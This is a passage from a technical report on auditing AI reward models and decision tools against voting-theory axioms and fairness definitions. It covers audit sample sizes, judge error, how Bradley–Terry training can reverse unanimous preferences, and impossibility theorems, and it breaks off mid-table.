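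The compromise rule, under which the draft with the most middle places wins, picks a Pareto-optimal outcome in 138 of the three tenants' 216 profiles. Each of those 138 decisions meets the first requirement but fails the second, because the rule doesn't pick a Pareto-optimal outcome in the other 78 profiles. The two requirements are still equivalent as instructions, since anyone who follows either will always pick a Pareto-optimal outcome.

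The paradox in the title is that following some axioms leads to decisions that violate them. Suppose the charity adopts this policy: if one draft beats all the others head-to-head, use the Copeland rule, which ranks drafts by their head-to-head results; otherwise, use the Borda count. A developer writes a program that does exactly this. But a voting rule is defined by its results on every possible profile, so the program never uses the Copeland rule or the Borda count, but a third rule called Black's rule. An auditor who takes the policy literally has to report a violation every time, even though the developer followed it perfectly.

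Abramowitz and Mattei prove that this cannot happen when an axiom determines a single outcome for each profile and concerns either only profiles and outcomes or only the rule. The charity can therefore rewrite its policy to require that the draft that beats all the others head-to-head wins or, if there is none, that the draft with the highest Borda score wins. An auditor can check compliance from the records.

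For the reward model, each test compares the judges' verdicts with two scores, so the auditor does not need to know how the model works. The 99% threshold goes beyond Abramowitz and Mattei's framework, which covers only deterministic rules and only axioms that a decision either obeys or violates. They name randomness as its main limitation and suggest graded axioms as future work.

### Why 299 cases?

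At 95% confidence, a reward model that gets 1% or more of unanimous pairs wrong should have at most a 5% chance of passing. (This does not mean that a model that passes has a 95% chance of complying, which also depends on how many bad models auditors test.)

If the requirement allows no violations in the sample, a model that is wrong exactly 1% of the time passes a test of n pairs with probability 0.99ⁿ. That probability is just over 5% for 298 pairs and 4.95% for 299, so the auditor needs 299 pairs to keep it below 5%.

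If the requirement allows k violations, the auditor needs the smallest n for which

Σ C(n, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ 0.05, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pairs out of n. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the general version of this formula for testing equipment. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic to decide how many simulations a safety analysis needs, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, list sample sizes that fit this requirement. The last two columns below show how often a reward model that complies would pass.

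| Violations allowed | Unanimous pairs needed | Chance of passing if 0.1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.5% are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |
| 4 | 913 | 99.8% | 52% |

A bad model has about the same chance of passing in every row, but a good one is much more likely to pass the larger tests. With 299 pairs, a model that is ten times better than the requirement still fails about a quarter of the time, so the 628-pair test seems worth the extra work. Hallee and Metzroth make a similar choice for a looser, 95% standard, recommending 153 simulations over the minimum of 59 because the smaller number tends to give overly cautious results.

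The percentages for reliability and confidence are easy to mix up. Collins's summary states that 29 trials without a failure show 95% reliability with 90% confidence, but the calculations later in the report are for 90% reliability with 95% confidence. The summary's percentages would require 45 trials. Swapping the two percentages in the reward model's requirement would cut the sample from 299 pairs to 90.

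Collins's formula also assumes independent trials. Four answers to one prompt make six pairs, so an auditor could collect 299 pairs from only 50 prompts. If the reward model handles one of those prompts badly, it may produce errors in several pairs at once. Using only one pair from each prompt avoids this problem.

Measurements can show whether a 1% tolerance is realistic, although no theory determines that figure. Nasipuri and colleagues used a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A simple reward model trained in the usual way reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences, and one produced by their method reversed 0.44%. A 1% tolerance falls between these rates, but a model with a true rate of 0.44% would pass the 628-pair test only about 48% of the time. The researchers also measured both rates on the comparisons they used to fit the models,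 so new cases would probably produce more violations.

### When the judges are wrong

All of this assumes that the judges' verdicts are correct. If 3% of the recorded unanimous verdicts are wrong, a perfect reward model will seem to be wrong on about nine of 299 pairs, and its chance of passing will be about 1 in 9,000. In the 628-pair test, its chance of passing will be about 1 in a million.

Judges' errors distort the test mainly by making split verdicts look unanimous. They rarely reverse a truly unanimous verdict. If three judges each make independent errors on 3% of pairs, all three will be wrong about the same pair only about once in 37,000 pairs. But a single error can make a split verdict look unanimous. A reward model that always prefers the more honest response never breaks the axiom, because whenever all three principles favour A, honesty does too. Suppose, though, that helpfulness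 and harmlessness favour B, honesty favours A, and the honesty judge wrongly picks B. The record shows three votes for B, so the model's correct preference for A looks like a violation. If the true verdicts are as random as coin tosses, this model will seem to violate the axiom in exactly 3% of the recorded unanimous cases.

The auditor could have three people judge each principle and use the majority's verdict. If their errors are independent, this would cut the error rate from 3% to about 0.26%, and the honesty-first model would pass the 628-pair test about 77% of the time. Asking the same AI judge three times would help much less, because it would probably repeat its mistakes.

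Rechecking only the apparent violations takes less work, but it can miss real ones. If the provider trained the reward model on verdicts from the same judges, the model may have learned their mistakes. The judges and the model would then rank the same wrong answer higher, and the test would record a success that nobody rechecks. The auditor should use judges who did not supply training data, and recheck a random sample of the successes too.

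### Evidence and the consequences of failure

Lam and colleagues describe two ways to gather the evidence. The auditor can test the system directly or verify records of tests the provider ran. They think direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, while verification can be more efficient in large audits if the provider has its own audit team.

It seems safer for the auditor to run this test, because a provider could repeat it until the model passed. A reward model that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh cases. If the provider runs the test, it should have to report every attempt.

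An explanation written after a decision is weak evidence of how the system made it. Abramowitz and Mattei give an example with three axioms that no rule can satisfy together. For every profile, there is an outcome that three different rules would all have produced, and each of these rules satisfies a different pair of the axioms. A provider could therefore give three stakeholders three reassuring explanations of the same outcome without having used any of those rules. The auditor should record the version of the system before the test begins.

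The requirement also has to distinguish a failed test from a proven breach. With 628 pairs, two violations or fewer are a pass. Three violations mean that the auditor has not established compliance, but they don't prove a breach, because a model that is wrong only 0.5% of the time would produce three or more in most tests. It takes at least 12 violations to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is above 1%. The requirement could treat 3 to 11 violations as inconclusive and allow one larger test with fresh cases, using limits that the auditor fixes in advance. After 12 or more, the provider would have to correct the reward model before using it again. Lam and colleagues think an audit needs a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people who rely on it can act. An inconclusive result is compatible with this if it has a specific consequence.

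### The finished requirement

For the charity's chatbot, the full version might look like this.

| Part | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Object | The reward model behind the current chatbot, identified by a fingerprint of its weights |
| Voters | Three trained people for each of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, none of whom supplied training data; the majority gives each principle's verdict |
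| Test cases | Prompts that the auditor draws at random from the past three months of use, with two of the chatbot's answers to each, until 628 pairs are unanimous |
| Violation | All three principles favour A, but the reward model does not score A strictly higher |
| Threshold | A pass requires at most two violations, which shows at least 99% compliance at 95% confidence |
| Evidence | All prompts, answers, verdicts and scores, including those for pairs without a unanimous verdict, and every attempt at the test |
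| Failure | 3 to 11 violations: one larger test with fresh cases. 12 or more: the provider corrects the reward model, and the auditor tests it again |

If the principles' verdicts were random, only one pair in four would be unanimous, so the auditor would need about 2,500 prompts and 22,600 individual judgments. At a minute each, the judgments would take about 380 hours.

The requirement does better than the bare axiom on ISAE 3000's five characteristics of a suitable criterion, but not on all of them.

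| Characteristic | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | Partial | The trustees care about the chatbot's replies, which the reward model influences only indirectly |
| Completeness | Weak | It ignores every pair on which the principles disagree, and counts a trivial violation the same as a dangerous one |
| Reliability | Good for very good or very bad models | If 0.5% of pairs are wrong, two auditors with separate samples would reach different initial results almost half the time |
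| Neutrality | Partial | It treats the three principles alike, but somebody chose those three, and tenants have no vote |
| Understandability | Fairly good | Most people can follow the rule, but may misread "95% confidence" |

The auditor must also be able to obtain the evidence. It can recruit the judges itself, but it cannot run this test without the provider's cooperation, because the provider holds the prompts from real use and the reward model's scores.

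## Do current preference-learning methods satisfy the axioms?

A reward model trained in the standard way can fail such a test even if its training data contain no mistakes. Researchers have proved that the training method can reverse a unanimous preference, but how often it does so in practice is much less certain.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

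P(someone prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the score, or reward. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 1 for A means about 73%. Each comparison in the training data adds a loss of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))), which is small if the model gave a high probability to the answer the annotator chose. Training minimises the total. If three of four annotators prefer A to B, the best lead for A is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, because that corresponds to a probability of exactly 75%.

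If each answer could have any score and every annotator compared every pair, the best scores would rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, which never reverses a unanimous preference. But a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a popular design in which a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and a small final layer turns the features into a score. In a linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the features, and training sets the weights.

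This restricts the possible rankings. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues, three answers each have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A positive weight produces one ranking and a negative weight produces its reverse, so four of the six possible rankings cannot occur.

### How a unanimous preference can lose

Luise Ge and six colleagues proved in 2024 that the best-fitting linear reward model can score answer B above answer A even when every voter prefers A. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses. It holds even if all voters rank all the answers, nobody makes a mistake, and a linear model could reproduce any one voter's ranking exactly.

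Hollender and Kraiczy found a simpler example with one voter, which could be a person or a principle such as honesty. Each answer has two features, and the voter ranks answers by a weighted sum with weights 0.5 and 1. The reward model's two weights must have squares that add up to 1, which fixes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The best-fitting weights are about 0.998 and 0.055.

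| Answer | Features | Voter's score | Reward model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.094 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The voter prefers c to b, but the reward model scores b higher. The voter's own direction, scaled to length 1, would have ranked all three answers correctly, but training does not select it because its total loss is larger.

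| Comparison | Loss with the voter's direction | Loss with the best-fitting direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Answer a is far from the other two, so aligning the weights with it makes two of the three predictions much more confident. Answers b and c are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds only 0.07 to the loss.

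The limit on length is essential here because, without it, the model could multiply the voter's weights by 1,000 and predict all three choices almost perfectly. Disagreement among several voters has much the same effect as a limit, because very large scores would make the model confidently wrong about some of them.

The proof by Micha and colleagues works this way. Suppose two thirds of voters rank a above b above c, one third rank them in reverse, and the features are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The best weights are about 0.47 and 0, so the model ignores the second feature. Now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and, by a smaller amount, more of the second. The minority prefers the copy because it dislikes the first feature, and the majority prefers it because it cares mostly about the second. The model still looks almost entirely at the first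 feature, so it scores the copy below c. (The published proof gives the majority equal weights on both features, which would make it prefer the original c. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect value and that correcting it saves the result.)

The same example violates *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the model can produce it.

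### Would a more complex model help?

Hollender and Kraiczy consider polynomial rewards, which can also use squares, products and higher powers of the features. For any fixed degree, they construct a dataset with three voters on which the best-fitting polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. The construction takes 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. It includes enough other answers to determine the whole polynomial, so the fit cannot be adjusted to rank the unanimous pair correctly. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, given suitable limits on the weights.

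These proofs fix the model's size first, then choose a dataset on which it fails. A provider could avoid failure on a particular dataset by using a large enough model, but no fixed size avoids failure on every dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Because this is unproven, an auditor can't cite their theorems as a finding about a commercial reward model.

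More features can also make majority preferences harder to satisfy. Suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can agree with all three preferences. A model with too few features to tell A from C gives them the same score and doesn't detect the conflict, but adding features to detect it doesn't resolve it. Dong and colleagues tested this on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, and found that overall prediction error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. However, they measured prediction error rather than axiom violations. Extra features probably do help with Pareto optimality, because unanimous preferences never form a cycle.

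### How often does it happen?

In an experiment by Nasipuri and colleagues, a model trained with the Bradley–Terry method reversed about 17 of roughly 750 unanimous preferences (2.24%), and one trained with their own method reversed about 3 (0.44%). They drew 500 questions at a time from a Google DeepMind collection of 2,710 and used standard sentence-comparison software to represent each answer with 768 features. The difference between the methods was much larger on pairs where the five people ranking the answers disagreed. The Bradley–Terry model went against the majority on 22.7% of those pairs, and theirs did so on 1.7%.

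Their method lets each answer's score deviate from the weighted sum by its own adjustment, so that the scores can respect every unanimous preference. It keeps these adjustments small and penalises comparisons that the weighted sum alone gets wrong. Only the weighted sum is deployed, since nobody would know the right adjustment for a new answer.

The number of features mattered at least as much as the method.

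| Questions | Features per answer | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, their method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 25 | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% |

In the tests with 500 questions, Bradley–Terry training did better on unanimous pairs whenever the number of features was reduced and worse only with all 768, so the headline comparison depends heavily on the set-up. The researchers also kept every weight between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry fit after at most 100 steps. Some of the reversals may come from those choices rather than from the loss.

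I would not carry the 2% figure over to a commercial reward model.

A commercial model adjusts its features as well as its final weights during training, so it may fit its training data far better. Any model is likely to do worse on new answers than on the comparisons it learned from.

Axiom violations need to be measured directly because a model can be accurate overall and still violate an axiom often. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks, for example, imitated a voting rule accurately but often violated neutrality. Their networks did better than the reward models on unanimous preferences, but they received everyone's rankings as input for each decision, whereas a reward model scores an answer without receiving anyone's preferences.

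### Near-copies and minorities

Adding a near-duplicate answer can also change which answer Bradley–Terry training ranks first. Suppose seven of ten voters rank three answers A, B, C and the other three rank them B, C, A. If each answer can have any score, the trained order matches the Borda count, so A comes first with 14 points, ahead of B with 13 and C with 3. Now add a near-copy of C, with voters evenly split between the copy and the original. B rises to 23 points and A only to 21, so B comes first, although no voter has changed how they rank A against B. Chatbots often produce several almost identical answers to a prompt, so this could easily happen by accident.

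*Clone robustness* is the axiom that adding near-copies should not distort the result in this way. Hollender and Kraiczy report that Ariel Procaccia and two colleagues showed in 2025 that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can satisfy it. In the example, A returns to first place if comparisons with C and comparisons with its copy each count half as much.

A chatbot may never give the answer a minority prefers, even when the scores are right. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an axiom called *population-proportional alignment*. If 20% of people rank an answer first, the system should give that answer with a probability of at least some fraction of 20%. Training that only maximises reward breaks this axiom, because if 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, it produces a chatbot that always answers A.

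Pairwise comparisons don't show exactly what share of people rank an answer first, but they give an upper limit, which is the answer's support against its strongest rival. Kim and colleagues set each answer's probability in proportion to this limit. Suppose 45% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 20% rank them C, A, B.

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of people who rank it first | 45% | 35% | 20% |
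| Support against its toughest rival | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| Probability under their method | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| Probability if training only maximises reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method gave every film at least 49% of its proportional share, while reward maximisation left some films with nothing. But people preferred the method's recommendation to a randomly chosen film only about 60% of the time, compared with 78% under reward maximisation. The axiom held only weakly for a small language model trained to answer questions about favourite colours, as at least one colour got less than a tenth of its share.

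Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet consistency, which would require the chatbot to answer A every time in the 51–49 case. Arrow's theorem is the best-known result of this kind. They also list RLHF as Pareto optimal, which seems to contradict the 2024 proof. The results differ because Kim and colleagues let each answer have its own score, while the 2024 proof concerns models that calculate scores from features. An auditor should find out which assumption fits the system before relying on either result.

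### Should the requirement cover the training data instead?

If an audit required the training method to always satisfy Pareto optimality, any provider that fits a linear reward model in the standard way would fail before the auditor ran any tests. That finding would be correct but not very useful, because a model that reverses one unanimous preference in 10,000 would get the same result as one that reverses one in ten.

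The provider could switch methods. Micha and colleagues designed one that satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Among the answers that a linear model can rank first without reversing any unanimous preference, it puts the one with the most head-to-head majority wins in first place. It fills the other places in the same way. Micha and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing methods. Nasipuri and colleagues add that the method can return nothing if no linear model respects every unanimous preference.

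Another option is to keep the standard loss and change the data. In the space of features, a comparison between two answers has a direction, which determines which answer each voter prefers, and a length, which affects how strongly the comparison influences the fit. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two voters differ and the comparisons have equal length and cover all directions evenly. The guarantee extends to answers outside the training data. They also construct a case in which the comparisons cover all directions evenly but their unequal lengths cause a violation. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even under ideal data, but they doubt that it is desirable there, since a group with 51% of the votes would completely determine the reward model's direction.

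The one-voter example illustrates both conditions. The voter's own direction is at an angle of 63° to the first feature.

| Treatment of the three comparisons | Best-fitting direction | Score of c (b scores 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 3° | −0.094 |
| Scaled to equal length | 45° | 0.0002 |
| Equal length, with a over b and a over c counting half each | 66° | 0.051 |

Giving the comparisons equal lengths only just corrects the order. The comparisons of a with b and of a with c point in nearly the same direction, so together they still influence the model too much. Halving their weight brings the model close to the voter's view.

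Some of this would be easy to put into a requirement. An auditor can check in the training code whether the provider scales comparisons to equal length. The auditor can also check whether the provider keeps each voter's verdict. Many developers keep only the majority's verdicts, and Micha and colleagues prove that no linear method that uses only those can always satisfy Pareto optimality.

A requirement for even coverage is much harder to specify. The theorem assumes a continuous spread of comparisons in every direction, which no finite dataset provides, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave the necessary sample size to future work. They suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, but there is no established threshold for how even the coverage must be. If training also changes the features, data that were balanced at the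 start may become unbalanced. For now, a data requirement should supplement a limit on the measured violation rate, not replace it.

When a model exceeds that limit, the auditor can also check whether the provider could have avoided it. Micha and colleagues describe a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, that checks whether any weights would respect a given list of preferences. To run it, the auditor would need the features of each answer, which requires more than black-box access. If some weights respect all the unanimous pairs, as in the one-voter example, the features were adequate and the violations came from how the model was fitted. If no weights do, reweighting the same comparisons can't remove every violation, and the provider needs better features or a different kind of model.

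## Which fairness definitions can be tested, and what if requirements conflict?

Testing axioms from voting theory requires a record of people's preferences, which few AI systems have. Most fairness definitions can be tested without one because they compare the decisions a system makes about different people, as New York's auditors do when they calculate impact ratios. But some of these definitions require evidence that is even harder to get, and several contradict each other.

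### Five definitions

Suppose a letting agency uses a tool to predict which applicants will fall behind on their rent. For each applicant, S is the predicted probability of falling behind. Ŷ is 1 if the tool flags the applicant, and Y is 1 if the applicant falls behind. A is the applicant's group, either a (under 30) or b (30 and over).

*Demographic parity* requires the tool to flag both groups at the same rate:

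P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to requiring equal flag rates. First, the agency could assess older applicants carefully, flag younger ones at random and still pass, as long as the rates matched. Second, if younger applicants do fall behind more often, a tool that made no mistakes would fail the requirement.

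*Equal error rates*, which Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 0, this equalises the false positive rate (FPR), the share of reliable payers whom the tool wrongly flags. For y = 1, it equalises the false negative rate (FNR), the share of those who fall behind whom the tool fails to flag. A tool that makes no errors always meets this requirement.

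*Calibration* requires a score to mean what it says in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) = s.

For instance, among applicants with a score of 30%, 30% of each group should fall behind. A looser version in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, requires only that the two groups' probabilities match at each score, whether or not they equal the score. *Predictive parity* applies the same idea to flags and requires the share of flagged people who fall behind, the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in both groups.

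*Individual fairness* ignores groups and requires similar treatment for similar people. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, write it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x, D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and d measures how different the two people are for the task. If d is 0.1 for two applicants, and the tool flags one with probability 0.15 and the other with probability 0.40, the difference of 0.25 is a breach because it exceeds 0.1.

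One such pair proves a breach, but 10,000 applicants make about 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that no method based on sampling can guarantee this property for all of them. Two nearly identical applicants can also fall on opposite sides of a sharp cut-off and get different flags, so the auditor may have to test the scores instead.

*Counterfactual fairness* asks whether the decision would have been different if the same person had belonged to the other group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) gives the formula as

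P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a).

X is what the tool knows about the person, a′ is the other group, and U is the background factors that stay the same. The test has to change everything that age affects, not just the age on the form. Suppose the tool flags anyone with a credit score below 650, and a 25-year-old has 620. If a short credit history lowers young people's scores by 40 points, this applicant would have scored 660 as an older person, so the flag is a breach. An auditor who thinks age has no effect on credit scores would find no breach.

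| Definition | Outputs | Group labels | True outcomes | Agreed measure of similarity | Causal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal error rates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Calibration | Yes, as scores | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Individual fairness | Yes, as probabilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual fairness | Yes, including for altered inputs | Yes | Not for the check itself | No | Yes |

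Demographic parity is the easiest definition to test, though providers can manipulate such tests. Definitions based on error rates require true outcomes, which are often missing. If the agency rejects everyone the tool flags, it never learns which of them would have paid. Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. Tools that predict reoffending usually rely on arrests, so if the police arrest one group more readily, a tool could have equal error rates in the arrest data and still be unfair.

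Few tasks have an agreed measure of similarity. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of two job applicants who each have one year of experience, one with a bachelor's degree and the other with a master's. It is hard to say how similar they are. Dwork and colleagues call access to such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure to be public, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it.

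A causal model is probably the hardest to justify. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) explains that counterfactual fairness is defined relative to the true causal model of the world, which people can only try to approximate. But *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) argues that purely statistical criteria cannot show how unfairness arises.

### What no audit can observe

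Even with all this evidence, an auditor would still need a reason to prefer one definition. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* shows that the reason depends on assumptions about qualities nobody can observe (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). For example, a college may want to admit people with grit, but it only sees their answers to a survey about grit.

Suppose one group of applicants averages 60 on an entrance test and another averages 50. There are two ways to interpret this:

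- "What you see is what you get": the test measures ability well, so the gap is real. A college that treats people with similar scores similarly is then being fair.
- "We're all equal": the groups have the same ability, and the test understates one group's by ten points. An applicant from that group who scores 55 is then as able as someone from the other group who scores 65, and a cut-off of 60 rejects the first and admits the second.

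Friedler and colleagues prove that individual fairness, applied to the scores, produces fair decisions under the first assumption. Under the second, group measures such as demographic parity prevent discrimination. But if the groups do differ in ability, demographic parity discriminates against the more able group.

The auditor sees averages of 60 and 50 either way, but other evidence can help. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African-American students. But the auditor can check a test only against other imperfect measures, such as college grades. Some people also hold the second view as a moral principle, which no data could refute. They accept that the groups differ but think the college should ignore differences that result from, say, bad schools.

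Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit with a different argument. Tests based only on decisions, groups and outcomes cannot distinguish between some situations with different causes, even where people might judge one fair and the other unfair.

### When the base rates differ

An auditor might hope to avoid choosing by requiring several definitions at once. This usually fails if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people who really fall behind. Chouldechova's identity shows why. If p is a group's base rate, then

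FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose 50% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones fall behind, and the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Under 30 | 30 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall behind | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
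| FNR | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

Among applicants who would have paid on time, younger ones are four times as likely to be flagged as older ones. The agency could lower the younger group's false positive rate to 5% by flagging only 125 of them, 100 correctly, but it would then miss 80% of the younger applicants who fall behind. Or it could wrongly flag another 120 older applicants, which would leave both groups with false positive and false negative rates of 20%. This would benefit nobody, and only half the flags for older applicants would then be correct.

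Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the two groups had equal PPVs and equal FNRs, those base rates alone would make the FPR about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because the tool missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

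Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that risk scores can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are calibration in each group, equal average scores for the two groups' positive cases, and equal average scores for their negative cases.

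The letting agency's numbers show why. Let u be the average score of people who pay on time and v the average score of those who fall behind, with the same values in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so

0.5u + 0.5v = 0.5 for younger applicants, and
0.8u + 0.2v = 0.2 for older ones.

The only solution is u = 0 and v = 1, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so replacing the tool with a human assessor would not help.

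Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. Whenever the groups' data differ, a tool that passes every test on the list violates some other criterion, even if the base rates are equal. They also find that adding well-chosen criteria to the list shrinks the worst remaining violation. The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because they count any difference in a group average as a violation of some criterion. An axiom needs somebody to argue for it, and perhaps nobody would argue for the criterion that the tool violates. Still, the theorem is a good reason for an audit report to name the criteria a tool passed instead of calling the tool fair.

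### Arrow's theorem

Voting axioms conflict too. Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. No rule that turns every possible profile of rankings into a collective ranking can then satisfy all of these axioms:

- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
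- *Nondictatorship*: no voter is such that, whenever that person prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.

The strict wording of Pareto matters here. If the axiom allowed ties, a rule that always declares all the options tied would satisfy all three axioms.

What makes the theorem hard to escape is that each axiom looks so modest. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives a profile that shows the difficulty, here with the charity's three drafts and 100 tenants:

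| Number of tenants | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Majority voting on each pair satisfies all three axioms, but here it produces a cycle, not a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, and here it gives B 120 points, C 95 and A 85. If the 45 tenants in the middle column move C from second place to last, A rises to 130 points and overtakes B, which stays at 120, although no tenant has changed the order in which they rank A and B. The Borda count therefore violates independence.

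A reward model's scores always produce a ranking. If the model has to handle any combination of annotators' rankings, it must violate at least one of Arrow's axioms. An auditor who required all of them could fail every such model without running a test.

Rules that return a single winner instead of a ranking face a similar problem. Endriss and Schmidtlein mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that with three or more options, no rule that always picks exactly one winner can meet all three of these conditions: every option wins under some profile of preferences, no one is a dictator, and no one ever gains by lying about their preferences.

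### What Mishra concludes for AI

Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback and concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically. He adds a theorem, involving Amartya Sen's liberalism axiom, that no rule can handle every combination of individual preferences, rank one option above another whenever everyone prefers it (the Pareto condition), and let at least two people each decide one private matter.

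To see how Sen's theorem works, suppose the charity's newsletter can feature Ana's story, Ben's story or neither. Each of them has the right to choose between their own story and neither. Ana prefers neither, then her own story, then Ben's. Ben prefers Ana's story, then his own, then neither. Ana's right therefore rules out her story, and Ben's rules out featuring neither. Both prefer Ana's story to Ben's, so the Pareto principle rules out Ben's, and no option is left.

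Mishra infers that a model trained democratically cannot respect everyone's private preferences, and that "universal" alignment by this method is impossible. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules, perhaps in the document they publish about each model, because two developers could turn identical preferences into different models that would be hard to compare in an alignment audit. He also recommends that developers align systems narrowly, for specific groups of users.

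The first recommendation is sound, but the impossibility claim goes too far. The theorems show that every rule fails on some profile, which does not imply that every system fails its users. The Borda count treats all voters equally, which is a large part of what Mishra means by democratic norms, and it gives up only independence. A chatbot can also answer different users differently, so many private matters don't need a collective decision. This supports narrow alignment but weakens the claim that any system trained this way will be misaligned with every user.

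### Would near misses be good enough?

An auditor could allow small gaps instead of demanding exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that meeting their conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but even a small tolerance can allow many more solutions. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) used a computer search to count the combinations of PPV, FNR and FPR that two groups could have. It found 3,640 with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations remained if the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

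The letting agency's base rates are 30 points apart. At its current accuracy, even the best use of a 5-point tolerance on PPV and FNR leaves the FPRs about 10 points apart. A more accurate tool could pass:

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
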